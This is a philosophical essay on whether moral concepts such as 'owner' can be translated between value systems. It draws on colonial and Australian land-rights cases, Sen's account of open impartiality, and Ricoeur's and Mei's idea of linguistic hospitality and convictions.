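# Translating moral concepts between value systems: charity, hospitality and shared reasons

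## The problem of understanding and agreeing across moral vocabularies

A value system here means the connected moral concepts, practices and authorities by which a group judges conduct. People who live by different value systems often have to settle something together, such as who may sell a piece of land or what a right protects, and their moral words may not match. Moral and political philosophers who study translation between value systems ask whether such people can understand each other's terms, and whether understanding leads them to reasons that both sides accept.

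### A dispute over the word "owner"

The British colonial government of Southern Nigeria used a 1903 ordinance to take some land at Apapa, on the mainland near Lagos, for a public purpose. Amodu Tijani, head chief of the Oluwa family and one of the landowning "white cap" chiefs of Lagos, claimed the full value of the land. The colony's Chief Justice, Speed, thought the government owed him much less because Tijani had "merely a seigneurial right" to manage the land and collect a nominal rent from the people living on it, not "absolute ownership". Tijani appealed to the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the colonies.

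Haldane's (1921) judgment in *Amodu Tijani v The Secretary, Southern Provinces* depended on what owning land meant in Lagos. He relied on an 1898 report by Rayner, an earlier Chief Justice. Rayner wrote that land there belonged to the community, the village or the family, and never to an individual. The chief had charge of the land, and people sometimes loosely called him the owner. Members who wanted a plot to farm or build on asked him for one. But he held the land somewhat as a trustee would. He could not make any important disposition of it without consulting the elders, and he needed their consent to grant any of it to a stranger.

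An English lawyer means something different by "owner". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "full liberal ownership" as the full range of rights to use a thing, to keep others out of it and to alienate it (sell it or otherwise pass it on). The anthropologist Rigsby, in *A survey of property theory and tenure types*, gives A. M. Honoré's longer list of eleven entries, which includes the right to manage the thing and the right to the income from it. Tijani had some of these rights, since he managed the land and drew a small tribute from it, but the community's members had the use of it and the elders had a say in any transfer. An English lawyer expects one person to hold all these rights, whereas around Lagos several people held them.

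So the question "Is the chief the owner?" had two honest answers, and the compensation depended on which one the court gave. Speed decided that Tijani was not an owner in the English sense and set the compensation accordingly. In Haldane's view, that left the community's own right to the land almost entirely out of account. He attributed the mistake to a habit, "operating at times unconsciously", of describing native title in terms that suit only legal systems descended from English law. The Privy Council reversed the decision. Haldane corrected the translation but still used an English phrase to fix the sum, allowing Tijani to claim for the occupied land as if he were transferring it "in full ownership". The money was to go to the members of his community, in shares that the local Native Council would set with the Governor's approval.

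### Comprehension, verdict and reasons

A case like this raises three questions that are easily confused. The first, about comprehension, is whether a judge in London could find out what people near Lagos meant when they called the chief the owner. The second, about the verdict, is how much the government should pay and to whom. The third is whether the parties share any reasons for that verdict. A shared reason is a consideration that both parties to a dispute accept as counting for a conclusion, and the government and the Oluwa family might have accepted the same payment without having any such reason in common.

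Two sides can understand each other and still disagree, and they can sign the same document without thinking alike, though people often assume otherwise.

A later land case shows that a judge can understand much of another people's system of law and still rule against them. In 1968 Yolngu clans on the Gove Peninsula, in northern Australia, sued to stop a bauxite mine. Their statement of claim in *Milirrpum and Others v Nabalco Pty Ltd and Commonwealth of Australia* (1970) called their interest in the land "proprietary" but also inalienable, meaning that nobody could sell it. The judge, Richard Blackburn, took great care over the words. Neate (2021), in *50 years after the Gove land rights judgment*, recounts that Blackburn quoted the Privy Council's warning about English terms and wrote that it was ringing in his ears. He found that the clans had a subtle and elaborate system of law, but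 reasoned that property generally implies rights to use, to exclude and to alienate, and that the clans' relation to their land did not fit. He thought the evidence made it easier to say that the clan belonged to the land than that the land belonged to the clan.

Blackburn also ruled against the clans because he was not satisfied that the same clans had held the same land in 1788, and because he held that communal native title had never been part of Australian law. It is hard to say whether he understood the clans and disagreed with them, or missed part of what they meant. Lavery's *'Not Purely of Law'* quotes their counsel telling him that their tie to the land was "far more real and significant" than fee simple, the fullest form of ownership in English law. A listener could understand that claim and still keep the word "property" for things people can sell.

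Agreement on a verdict can also come without agreement on reasons. The philosopher Mei points out in *Are Reasons Enough?* that Native North Americans, the True Levellers of seventeenth-century England and followers of the American land reformer Henry George all reject outright private ownership of land, but they do so from different moral traditions. Two parties can also sign the same text while understanding its key word differently, and may find out only years later that they never understood each other.

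### Sen's distinction

The distinction between comprehension and the other two questions comes from the economist and philosopher Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*. He separates two ways in which ethical talk can be more than subjective. The first is "comprehension and communication" on an objective basis, which means that other people can understand what a person believes and says. The second is "objective acceptability", which means that people can debate whether a claim is correct. Sen writes that the two are connected but not the same.

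Sen's example comes from 1790, when the radical writer Mary Wollstonecraft attacked the British politician Edmund Burke for defending American independence while keeping silent about American slaves. Sen finds two steps in her attack. She begins with exposition, showing that Burke's unqualified defence in effect settles slavery on "an everlasting foundation". She then objects that a defence of liberty which leaves some people out is not impartial. Readers have no reason to consider this objection until they accept her account of Burke's position, though they could accept the account and still side with Burke.

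Sen holds that understanding depends on knowing conventions. He retells a well-known Cambridge story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and the Italian economist Piero Sraffa. Wittgenstein said that one understands a statement by looking at its logical form. Sraffa brushed his chin with his fingertips, a Neapolitan gesture of scepticism, and asked what the logical form of that was. Sraffa later told Sen that he could not remember any such occasion. An observer needs to know the Neapolitan convention to recognise the doubt in the gesture, but can recognise it without sharing it.

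The same point applies to anyone who wants to change moral opinion. Drawing on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, Sen describes a "dual task" for reformers, who have to use the existing rules of expression both to be understood and to propose things that people do not yet accept.

A claim is acceptable in Sen's sense when the reasoning behind it stands up to open public scrutiny, however many people accept it. Two exhausted parties who sign a bargain just to end their quarrel have agreed on a verdict, but that verdict may or may not be acceptable in this sense. Sen does not go on to distinguish the verdict from the reasons for it at this point, because for him examining whether a claim is correct largely means examining the reasoning for it. The distinction matters more to people who doubt that the reasoning will ever converge. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping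 consensus" for agreement on political principles that each party supports for its own reasons.

### Words that carry a judgement

"Owner" is a normative term, a word used to say what ought to be done or what is good or bad. "Just" and "rude" are more obvious examples, since "owner" can seem purely descriptive until one asks what difference ownership makes. Rigsby analyses owning as a relation among three parties, in which A owns B as against C. If a woman owns a bicycle, other people should not ride off on it without asking her. He also cites Snare's remark that a stolen apple looks no different from any other apple. To recognise the theft, one has to know who was entitled to do what with the apple.

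Philosophers further sort evaluative words into thin and thick. Thin terms, such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong", evaluate but describe very little. Thick terms, such as "selfish", "cruel" and "courageous", both evaluate and describe. Suppose a man eats the last slice of cake after his sister asked him to save it for her. If a friend reports that he did something bad, a listener learns almost nothing about what happened. If the friend says he was selfish, the listener learns that he put himself ahead of somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label "thick" for such concepts to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1985 described their use as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". The facts determine whether the word applies, and if it does, it often gives someone a reason to act.

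Thick terms cause much of the trouble for translators, because many of them belong to a particular way of life. "Chaste" belongs to a certain sexual morality, and "noble", in one of its uses, to a culture of honour. An outsider's language may have no word that applies to the same acts and conveys the same judgement of them. (Philosophers disagree about whether the judgement is part of such a word's meaning or only of its customary use.) "Owner" has a similar double character, since certain facts must hold before it applies, and once it applies, it affects what people may do. It is not a textbook thick term, though, because calling someone an owner is neither praise nor blame.

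Connotation is what a word conveys beyond its plain reference, including approval, disapproval and the practices that go with it. A woman who will not change her mind is "firm" to her friends and "pig-headed" to her opponents, though both are describing the same refusal. A translator can get the reference right and the connotation wrong. Calling a white cap chief an "owner" identifies the right man, but an English reader will also assume that he may sell the property and keep the money. Mei stresses that even speakers of the same language can attach different customs and norms to a word without noticing.

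Two views are incommensurable if there is no common standard by which anyone could compare them. For example, two sisters might disagree about selling their late mother's ring because one judges by what the money would do for the family and the other by what a daughter owes her dead mother. Even if each fully understands the other, their views are incommensurable if they accept no further standard for weighing the family's benefit against that duty.

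The sisters have no translation problem, but writers on the subject often link the lack of a common standard with untranslatability. Mei, for example, applies "incommensurable" to whole "ethical orders" (the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's term for value systems), and explains it by saying that the values of one order are largely untranslatable into another. Saying that two entire moral traditions lack a common standard is also a much bigger claim than saying so of two opinions about a ring.

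### Four answers and where they part

Sen holds that public debate can lead opposed parties to shared reasons if it also admits the views of people outside the group concerned, a test he calls open impartiality, though he expects some conflicts to remain. Ricoeur holds that each party must first understand the other's convictions, the inherited moral commitments that guide judgement before anyone has fully justified them. He says this requires "linguistic hospitality", which means receiving a foreign way of speaking into one's own language without claiming a perfect match. The American philosopher Donald Davidson holds that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that the speaker is largely coherent and largely right, a rule known as the principle of charity. He concludes that people who understand each other already share a good deal. The Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre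 holds that an outsider can understand a rival moral tradition only by learning it from within, as a child learns a first language, and only then can judge between that tradition and their own.

Much of the disagreement is about where common ground comes from. Davidson thinks it exists as soon as interpretation succeeds. Ricoeur and MacIntyre think people have to work for it. Ricoeur describes this work as hospitality, in which people receive a stranger's words into their own language, while MacIntyre thinks they have to immerse themselves in the stranger's language.

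They also differ over the outside observer. Sen wants to hear from people with no part in the dispute, because they may notice a prejudice that everyone inside it shares. On Mei's account, Ricoeur thinks that no third person could stand fully above both sides, because that would require a neutral language that could express both views without loss. MacIntyre also denies that there is neutral ground between traditions.

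They also disagree about what would count as success. Sen looks for reasons that can survive scrutiny from many positions. Ricoeur, as Mei reads him, puts mutual understanding first and thinks consensus may grow out of it. Where the search for common reasons stalls, others would settle for a common rule. In the Lagos case, the sides would agree on who receives the money for the land at Apapa, and each would keep its own account of why.

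## Sen: public debate can produce reasons both sides accept

Sen calls it a lazy resolution when two communities with different moral vocabularies end an argument by saying "you are right in your community and I am right in mine". He accepts that some disagreements will last, but he thinks people can find out which ones only by arguing. He argues that a person's position affects what they see, so the debate should include the views of strangers.

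### Seeing from a position

The sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth. Anyone on the earth would see this, though someone on the moon would not. Sen calls an observation positionally objective if other people could confirm it from the same position.

Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, quote a 1993 paper in which Sen defines a person's position broadly. It includes any condition that may influence observation and can apply to different people, such as knowing a particular language or having particular concepts. By that definition, a Lagos elder and an English lawyer occupy different positions when they watch a chief sign away a plot of family land. The lawyer sees an owner selling, while the elder sees a trustee exceeding his powers.

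Some moral judgements ought to depend on a person's position. Sen allows that a mother may give special weight to her own children's interests. But if she is also the official who hands out school places, she should not favour them in that role, because it requires her to ignore whose children they are.

A position can also mislead a whole population. When Sen wrote, people in Kerala lived longer than people in any other Indian state but reported the most illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh died much younger and reported very little. Sen argues that people in Kerala knew more about what could be wrong with them because they had more schooling and better public health services. He also cites a study of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, in which widows hardly ever reported "indifferent health" while widowers complained of it a great deal. He borrows Marx's term "objective illusion" for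 a belief that people naturally form from their position but that proves false when they compare it with what can be seen from other positions.

Sen calls this comparison trans-positional assessment. Suppose a society discourages girls from studying science, and people there conclude from the shortage of women scientists that women are bad at it. They are right about the shortage, but they could learn that their conclusion is wrong from a society that gives women the same chances as men. In the 1993 paper, which Mei quotes, Sen describes the result as "synthesizing different views from distinct positions". He doubts that anyone can escape every position, and asks only for a less confined view.

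Mei presents this as something a group does among its own members, with outsiders joining later. In *The Idea of Justice* the two steps happen together, because the evidence that corrects the belief about women scientists comes from abroad.

### Why strangers get a hearing

Rawls imagined citizens choosing principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own interests or place in that society. He called this situation the original position. Sen thinks it deals well with selfishness, since a rich man who does not know he is rich cannot tailor the tax rules to suit himself. But the people choosing all belong to one society, and nothing in the procedure would expose a prejudice they all share.

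Sen calls a procedure of this kind closed impartiality. It consults only the "focal group", the people for whom the judgement is being made. Open impartiality allows outsiders to be consulted too, and in some cases requires it.

Sen's model is the "impartial spectator" of Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith advised people to examine their own conduct as they imagine a fair and impartial spectator would. He thought that real spectators also help, and that talking with a stranger improves our judgement more than talking with a friend. He gave infanticide in ancient Athens as an example of what can happen without outside spectators. Even Plato and Aristotle supported it, and they did not know of societies that managed well without it.

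Sen gives two grounds for listening to someone. The decision may directly involve them, which he calls "membership entitlement", or they may see something the parties have missed, which he calls "enlightenment relevance". A lawyer from a third country where families hold land jointly would have had no claim to the money for Apapa, but could have told the Chief Justice that land can belong to people who have no power to sell it. Such a person advises rather than arbitrates, so the parties may reject the advice.

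Sen finds three faults in closed impartiality:

- **Exclusionary neglect.** The group's decisions affect people who had no voice in them. American handling of the 2008 financial crisis, for example, affected people in every country that traded with the United States.
- **Inclusionary incoherence.** The group's decision can change who belongs to the group. Suppose one set of institutions would lead to a population of five million and another to six million. If six million people take part in the choice and pick the first, a million of those who chose will never exist. If five million take part and pick the second, a million people will live under institutions they had no part in choosing.
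- **Procedural parochialism.** The procedure removes each member's bias towards their own interests but leaves in place the biases that all the members share.

Mei interprets the second fault differently, as excluding people because their beliefs are inconsistent with the group's own. Sen's point is about membership and would hold even if everyone had the same beliefs. The first and third faults matter more for disputes between value systems.

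Sen directs these criticisms at Rawls's procedure, not his outlook. He quotes a 1991 letter in which Rawls described himself as having "a kind of cosmopolitan view of world society". Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory also has plenty of room for open impartiality. If Elmore is right, Sen has misjudged Rawls's theory, but the case for consulting outsiders is unaffected.

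A group that sees no need for outsiders is a harder case for Sen. He mentions the Taliban's demand that only Islamic clerics committed to Sharia should try Osama bin Laden. Those clerics could have been impartial in the closed sense, neither favouring the accused nor bearing him a grudge. Sen concedes that this involves no internal contradiction, but he thinks closed impartiality is a serious problem for people who want their principles to hold universally. It is also hard to defend when the verdict will bind people who do not share the judges' code, as it does in most disputes over land.

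### New proposals in old words

Sen thinks strangers can usually follow the argument, as they must if they are to contribute much. His remarks on language, including the story of Sraffa's gesture, explain what they need to know. The young Wittgenstein had held that a sentence represents a state of affairs much as a picture does, by having the same logical form. After he returned to Cambridge in 1929, talks with Sraffa helped to change his mind, and he came to hold that words get their meaning from the conventions of the people who use them. He told a friend that Sraffa had taught him an "anthropological way" of looking at philosophical problems. Sraffa had worked closely with Gramsci, who wrote that we are all "conformists of some conformism or other". Sen also cites Vivian Walsh, who described a "triple entanglement" of fact, convention and value in ethical language.

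Sen thinks people debate using the conventions they already have, not a neutral language, so reformers have the dual task of using those conventions while challenging them. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), for example, Wollstonecraft used a phrase her readers already knew, "the rights of men", to make an unfamiliar demand. She argued that nobody could defend those rights without taking a similar interest in the rights of women.

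The Yolngu clans attempted something similar at Gove with the word "proprietary", and the judge held them to its usual implications, including a right to sell. Using an established term made their claim intelligible to him, but it also helped to defeat the claim. Mei raises this point against Sen and argues that people's deepest convictions may not be expressible in such terms at all.

Sen answers more general doubts about understanding by arguing that people confuse understanding with agreement. Two people who genuinely disagree must already understand what they disagree about. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from a quarrel that the two sides cannot communicate. But it does not help the two sides tell whether they genuinely disagree or misunderstand each other, and Sen says little about how they would learn each other's conventions.

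### The flute and the field

People who understand each other perfectly may still disagree. Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne says she should have it because she is the only one who can play it. Bob says he should have it because he is so poor that he has no other toys. Carla says she should have it because she spent months making it. None of them disputes the others' facts.

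An economic egalitarian would tend to favour Bob and a libertarian would favour Carla. A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness overall, would probably lean towards Anne but would have to consider how much more a toy might mean to Bob. Although all three children want the flute for themselves, each also has an argument that someone with no stake could make. Sen does not think impartial scrutiny must eliminate all but one of these arguments.

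Sen still sees a use for debate, because people who weigh such considerations differently will agree on many comparisons. Suppose a village has a newly cleared field to give to one of four families. The villagers appeal to the same three grounds as the children: who would make the best use of it, who has the least, and who did the work.

| Family | Expected harvest (sacks) | Land already held (acres) | Days spent clearing the field |
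|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 50 | 6 | 20 |
| Cooper | 40 | 2 | 30 |
| Mason | 30 | 4 | 10 |
| Potter | 20 | 8 | 5 |

By harvest, the order is Baker, Cooper, Mason, Potter. By need, with the least land first, it is Cooper, Mason, Baker, Potter. By work done, it is Cooper, Baker, Mason, Potter.

Four families make six pairs. All three criteria rank Cooper above Mason, and they rank Baker, Cooper and Mason above Potter, so four pairs are settled. Baker against Cooper and Baker against Mason stay open. Cooper ranks above Baker on two of the three criteria, but counting the criteria like votes would assume that they all matter equally, and the villagers may disagree about that. Sen calls the settled part the "intersection" of the rankings. It is a partial ordering, which means it ranks only some of the pairs.

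The village can now rule out the Potters, who come last on every count, and the Masons, who lose to the Coopers on every count. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option "maximal" if no other available option is better, and "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other. The two remaining families, the Bakers and the Coopers, are maximal but not optimal. Sen thinks it reasonable to choose either. Refusing to choose would repeat the mistake of Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better.

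Some gaps in a ranking are "tentative" and may close with more information or thought. If the Bakers turned out to have overestimated their harvest and could expect only 35 sacks, Cooper would beat Baker on all three criteria and be the best choice. Other gaps are "assertive", meaning that people have finished reasoning and concluded that neither option ranks above the other. Sen's example is a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both.

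Sen separates this problem from that of having no common unit of measurement. A person who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both on one scale. Similarly, the villagers settle four pairs out of six without a rate of exchange between sacks, acres and days. This suggests that two value systems can agree on some things without a common measure. Sen expects the gravest injustices to be among the settled pairs. People can agree that slavery is wrong without knowing whether a top tax rate of 40 per cent is more just than one of 39.

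It is less clear that the villagers have come to share any reasons. If one cared only about harvests, another only about need and a third only about work, they would all still prefer Cooper to Mason, each for a different reason. That would be close to Rawls's overlapping consensus. Mei acknowledges that "shared reasons" is Mei's term, not Sen's. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had written of "reasons that we can share" when discussing Sen. Sen builds on a test from another American philosopher, Thomas Scanlon, who asks whether others could reasonably reject the grounds someone offers.

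Matching conclusions are not enough to pass that test. A villager who cares mainly about harvests has to consider whether he can reasonably dismiss the Coopers' need. If he cannot, need becomes a reason for him too, though perhaps a weaker one than it is for his neighbour. So on Sen's account, debate is most likely to produce shared reasons that people weigh differently.

Sen does not predict that everyone will be persuaded. He says that arguments for slavery fail under impartial scrutiny, but that this does not mean every slave-owner would give up his slaves. Experiments would have to test whether real debates change people's minds.

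### Better reasons, religious reasons and true ones

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill reviewed *The Idea of Justice* in 2010. According to Mei, she was reluctant to give up standards by which some reasons count as better than others. Sen often speaks as though debate will sort good reasons from bad, but it is hard to see how debate could do this without such standards.

Sen argues that people can compare two arrangements without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like, just as they can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. This does not answer O'Neill, because people comparing mountains still need to agree on what height is. A better reply is that Sen does have standards, though modest ones. A reason fails if it depends on a factual illusion, if it serves only the speaker's interests, or if it protects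 some people's liberty and ignores other people's for no good reason. These standards would rule out many bad arguments, including the ones for slavery, but they would not rank the children's three claims to the flute, a result Sen accepts. According to Mei, O'Neill follows Kant in expecting standards of reason to emerge gradually from public discussion.

The American philosopher Gerald Gaus had a different complaint. In a passage Mei quotes, he finds it revealing that Sen's book never offers "a serious discussion of religious perspectives" or of a religious person's social world. Sen could point to his pages on Akbar, the Mughal emperor who arranged dialogues in Agra in the late sixteenth century among Hindus, Muslims, Christians, Jains, Parsees, Jews and atheists. Akbar held that reason must come first, since anyone who disputes this has to give reasons. He also refused to ban religious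 rituals he disliked.

Yet Akbar's reason for tolerating the rituals tends to support Gaus. He said that a ban would stop an "insensitive simpleton" from remembering God at all. A worshipper is unlikely to see this as the reason the ritual matters.

Sen's reading of the good Samaritan is a better reply. A lawyer believes that he has duties only to his neighbours, and Jesus tells him about a wounded man whom a priest and a Levite pass by and a Samaritan helps. When Jesus asks which of them was the man's neighbour, the lawyer has to name the one who helped. A religious teacher changes whom the word "neighbour" covers by reasoning from a duty that his listener already accepts. The argument would not have persuaded somebody who recognised no duty to neighbours, and a believer who holds a duty on authority alone may give others in a debate just as little to reason from.

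Rasmussen and Den Uyl (2016) object to the link Sen makes between fairness and truth, arguing that he confuses impartiality with ethical objectivity. Impartiality certainly doesn't guarantee objectivity. A judge at a baking contest, for example, may have no favourites and still give the prize to the wrong cake. Sen's wording sometimes invites the objection, as when he refers in *Reason and Justice* to "objectivity in the form of impartiality".

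But Sen has a defence. He admits that careful reasoning can miss the truth and that a careless method can reach it, as a stopped watch shows the right time twice a day. In the same lecture, he says his argument is compatible with Scanlon's view that claims about reasons can be correct or incorrect. So Rasmussen and Den Uyl's objection is weaker if Sen treats impartial scrutiny as a way of testing moral claims rather than as what makes them true.

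Sen would then have to explain why the test is a good one, and his account of positions gives him part of an answer. If a mistake comes from people's position, someone in a different position is more likely to notice it. This argument works well for the belief that women cannot do science, which further observation can refute, but less well for the flute, because the children already agree on the facts and a stranger would see the same three claims.

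## Ricoeur and Mei: convictions must be understood before reasons can be shared

Sen's three children all want the same flute, and each knows what the others mean by "poor" or "made". Ricoeur was more interested in people who cannot assume they understand each other's words. He began translating a book by the German philosopher Edmund Husserl into French while he was a prisoner of war in the early 1940s, and late in life he came to see the translator's work on a foreign text as a model for how strangers can deal with each other. Mei uses that model to argue that Sen asks people to exchange reasons too early, before they have understood the convictions behind them.

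### Translating without a neutral language

Ricoeur (2006), in *On Translation*, argues that there is no "third text" that states the meaning in a neutral language and against which a translation could be checked. A critic who dislikes a translation can only offer another one and try to show that it is better.

Some philosophers hoped to build a neutral language. Leibniz, for instance, wanted a lexicon of simple ideas with rules for combining them. Ricoeur thinks such projects fail because people do not agree on what the simple ideas are and nobody can show how real languages would follow from them. He also rejects the opposite view, that languages divide up the world so differently that translation is impossible. Merchants, ambassadors and spies have always translated, and he remarks that bilinguals would have to be schizophrenics if translation were impossible.

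So a translator aims at what Ricoeur calls "equivalence without identity". Scott Davidson (not Donald Davidson) gives an example in *Linguistic Hospitality* (2012). William James asked whether life is worth living and answered that "it depends on the liver", meaning both the organ and the person doing the living. His French translator wrote "question de foie". *Foie* (liver) sounds exactly like *foi* (faith), so French readers still get a pun on the organ, but they also get a remark about faith that James did not make.

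Sometimes the translator's language has no close equivalent, and the translator has to make one. Ricoeur calls this "constructing comparables", a phrase he adapts from Marcel Détienne, a scholar of ancient Greece. Roman writers used *virtus* for the Greek *aretē* (excellence) and *civis* for *politēs* (citizen). In Ricoeur's view, the translators made these words match, although readers who grow up with such pairs suppose that they always did.

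Ricoeur's most extreme case comes from François Jullien, a French scholar of China, who held that Chinese thought had no concept of time like Aristotle's. Jullien explained in French what it had instead, using ordinary words such as "seasons" and "occasions". In *The Limits and Cognitive Resources of Translating*, Simonotti (2022) recounts Ricoeur's reply that there was no independent language in which to judge both Chinese and Greek thought, and that Jullien was constructing comparables in French.

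Ricoeur adds that good translators begin with the culture and its texts and choose individual words last. A translator who began with a dictionary might call a Lagos chief the "owner" without further explanation. One who began with how Lagos families held land might write "trustee", or keep "owner" and explain that this kind of owner cannot sell. Neither English word is exact, but the second translator knows how each differs from the chief's role.

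In the Gove case, a translator following Ricoeur might have stretched the word "property" to cover land that nobody can sell. Judges have less freedom than translators, though, because stretching a legal term can change the rights of people who are not parties to the case.

### Linguistic hospitality and the exchange of memories

A translator has a duty to both the foreign author and the reader at home, and can easily fail either. A version that stays close to the original may be hard to read, and one that reads easily may hide how foreign the author is. Ricoeur thinks translators have to give up the hope of a perfect version, much as a mourner accepts a loss. They can then enjoy living in someone else's language and receiving foreign words into their own, which he calls linguistic hospitality.

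Ricoeur suggests that religions resemble foreign languages, since each has a vocabulary and a grammar that outsiders must learn before they can understand it. People do the same work within a single language, where a word may have connotations known only to one class or circle. They rephrase what they said, but Ricoeur observes that their explanations often make the misunderstanding worse.

Ricoeur calls his comparison with religions a "risky" analogy and leaves it as a question. Scott Davidson also points out that Ricoeur never discussed linguistic hospitality at length. Anyone who wants to use it to settle disputes, as Mei does, has to supply much of the theory.

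An essay on Europe that Ricoeur published in 1992, the year of the Maastricht Treaty, supplies part of what is missing. Foran (2015), in *An Ethics Of Discomfort*, explains that it offered three models for bringing Europe's peoples together. Two of them were translation and the exchange of memories, in which peoples retell their histories in light of one another's accounts. Ricoeur thought that a nation makes itself hard for others to talk to if it always commemorates its founding in the same way, as an event that meant one thing to one people. He also thought that most founding events were acts of violence that people justified afterwards. On the anniversary of the British landing at Sydney in 1788, for example, many Australians celebrate the beginning of their country, while many Aboriginal people mourn an invasion.

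The third model was forgiveness. Ricoeur's examples were the West German chancellor Willy Brandt in Warsaw and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in Jerusalem. He thought forgiveness could relieve the pain of the debt one people owes another, so that both sides could imagine a different future. He did not think it cancels the debt, or that anyone should forget what is owed.

The exchange of memories can explain convictions that a dictionary cannot. An outsider may learn that a people's word for their land also means "mother" and still not know why they would rather go to prison than sign a lease. The history of how they lost other land may explain it. Experiments are needed to find out whether hearing such histories changes anyone's attitude.

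### What a conviction is

Suppose a company wants to buy a field where a family has buried its dead for two hundred years. Ruth, one of the family, refuses to sell. When the company's agent asks why, she says that you don't sell your dead. She has never had to defend this and may not be able to do it well, but she was sure of it long before the agent arrived.

Ruth has a conviction in Ricoeur's sense, an inherited commitment that she relies on before she has justified it. Mei explains that holding such a conviction means believing *in* something rather than believing *that* something is so. Convictions belong to a whole order of values, and people begin to justify them when forced to by a conflict.

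Ruth objects to selling the field because she thinks nobody should sell their dead. Ricoeur holds that a moral conviction would have no force without some claim to hold for everyone. But he calls the conviction an "inchoative" universal, meaning one that has only begun to make good its claim. Ruth has not yet worked out what hers implies, such as whether it would be wrong to move the graves to a churchyard and then sell the field. If she met people who scatter their ashes at sea, she might decide that she had been defending respect for the dead, and that keeping the field was only one way of showing it. Ricoeur compares working out a conviction in this way to what judges do when they apply a law to a case that lawmakers did not foresee.

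This can look circular, because Ruth will use other inherited values to judge the one in question. Mei replies on Ricoeur's behalf that people who disagree with Ruth can put her whole order of values under strain, so that she has to revise it. She revises it herself, from within, and nobody imposes another order on her. Mei admits that there is no guarantee Ruth will do this.

Ricoeur also treats impartiality as part of people's inherited values. A judge tries to be fair to strangers because her own tradition has taught her that they deserve a hearing. While Sen asks which other viewpoints she should consult, Ricoeur explains why she is willing to consult them, and his explanation allows different traditions to understand fairness differently.

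### Mei's case against Sen

Mei accepts that Sen takes people's differences seriously. The complaint is that Sen expects public debate to turn values into reasons without much loss. The argument has three premises:

1. People who use the same word may attach different connotations and norms to it without noticing.
2. Their convictions lie deeper than the reasons they give for them.
3. A debate conducted under existing rules makes them restate their convictions in accepted terms, and this changes what they are saying.

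Mei concludes that two parties may sincerely agree on reasons while the convictions that caused their conflict remain unchanged. They need to understand those convictions first.

Sen would accept that words hide connotations, since he says much the same himself. He and Mei disagree about how much trouble this causes.

Ruth's case makes the claim about depth plausible. If the agent proved to her that the dead cannot mind, she would probably go on refusing and look for another way to explain herself. Her conviction does not depend on any one argument. But a deep conviction can still change, and on Ricoeur's own account, argument with outsiders is one of the things that can change it.

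The claim about restatement is the most original part of the argument, because it describes something that goes wrong even when everyone means well. Mei has in mind the helpful question "Is what you mean this…?" Suppose a mediator asks Ruth whether she means that the field has great sentimental value. She says yes, because it is roughly true and she wants to go home. But a company can pay for sentimental value, so they spend the next hour discussing how much, and by the time Ruth notices, she seems to have agreed that her dead have a price.

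This shows that restating a conviction can change it, but not that it must. Ruth could have said no, and a more careful mediator could have asked her what she would think of a neighbour who took the money. Mei's third premise is true of many debates, but Sen could reply that those were bad debates.

Mei also applies Ricoeur's point about neutral languages to Sen's outside observer. A lawyer from a third country who comes to advise on land in Lagos brings her own country's legal terms, which gives the parties a third vocabulary to deal with. This isn't a serious objection to Sen, because he asks only that the observer come from elsewhere, not that she stand above both sides. A third vocabulary may well reveal an assumption that the other two share.

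### The land example

Mei's main example is usufruct, under which people possess land only for as long as they live on it or use it to produce something. Those who favour usufruct often also favour a land value tax, which is a tax on what a site is worth without its buildings. Suppose two neighbouring plots are each worth £100,000 without buildings, and the annual tax is 3 per cent. One owner has built a bakery and the other has left the land unused. Both owe £3,000 a year, so the baker pays nothing extra for having built, and her neighbour owes the full tax even though the land produces nothing.

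An economist can recommend this tax without having an opinion on whether land should be private property. Mei thinks modern economics makes that question hard even to raise. The classical economists treated land as a factor of production distinct from labour and capital. Since the 1870s, most of their successors have counted it as part of one of the other two. If a field is just another piece of capital, owning one seems no more objectionable than owning a loom.

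Supporters of Henry George, the True Levellers and Native North Americans all object to it anyway. George argued that people own what they make, that nobody made the land, and that its value comes from the community around it. The True Levellers, who began digging and planting common land in Surrey in 1649, believed that God had made the earth a common treasury for everyone. Native North Americans belong to hundreds of peoples with different customs, some of whom speak of the land as a relative.

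Imagine one person from each group at a public hearing on the tax. The chairman asks whether it would discourage people from leaving land idle. All three say yes, and the clerk records that they agree on a reason for the tax. George's supporter is fairly satisfied. The True Leveller is not, because a rich man may still fence off a hill if he pays the tax on it. The witness who regards the hill as a relative may be offended by the idea of assessing its value. If an economist later comes up with a more efficient tax, the chairman will see no reason to keep this one, and the witnesses' anger will surprise him.

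Mei argues that a person can see the "expediency and sufficiency" of the tax without seeing why exclusive claims to land are ethically prohibited. Mei thinks the chairman's side would gain from understanding this too. They might begin to see the tax as an ethical practice, and notice that Adam Smith also relied on ethical norms when he upheld private landownership.

The example shows clearly that people can agree on a policy, and even on a reason for it, while their convictions stay hidden. It is weaker evidence that convictions resist translation, because a few sentences of English can explain why the True Leveller would be dissatisfied. But those sentences may not convey the authority that "common treasury" had for a hungry labourer in 1649 who believed the words were God's own teaching. The chairman could also have learned a lot just by asking the witnesses whether they thought anyone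 should own the hill at all.

### Learning, deadlines and goodwill

Mei holds that one order of values is largely untranslatable into another, but also advises outsiders to learn a rival order. If Mei is right about translation, it is hard to see how they could. One could reply that they can learn it as children learn a first language, without translating it. But outsiders who succeed will then know both orders, and can explain one to people who know only the other, even if the explanation has to be long.

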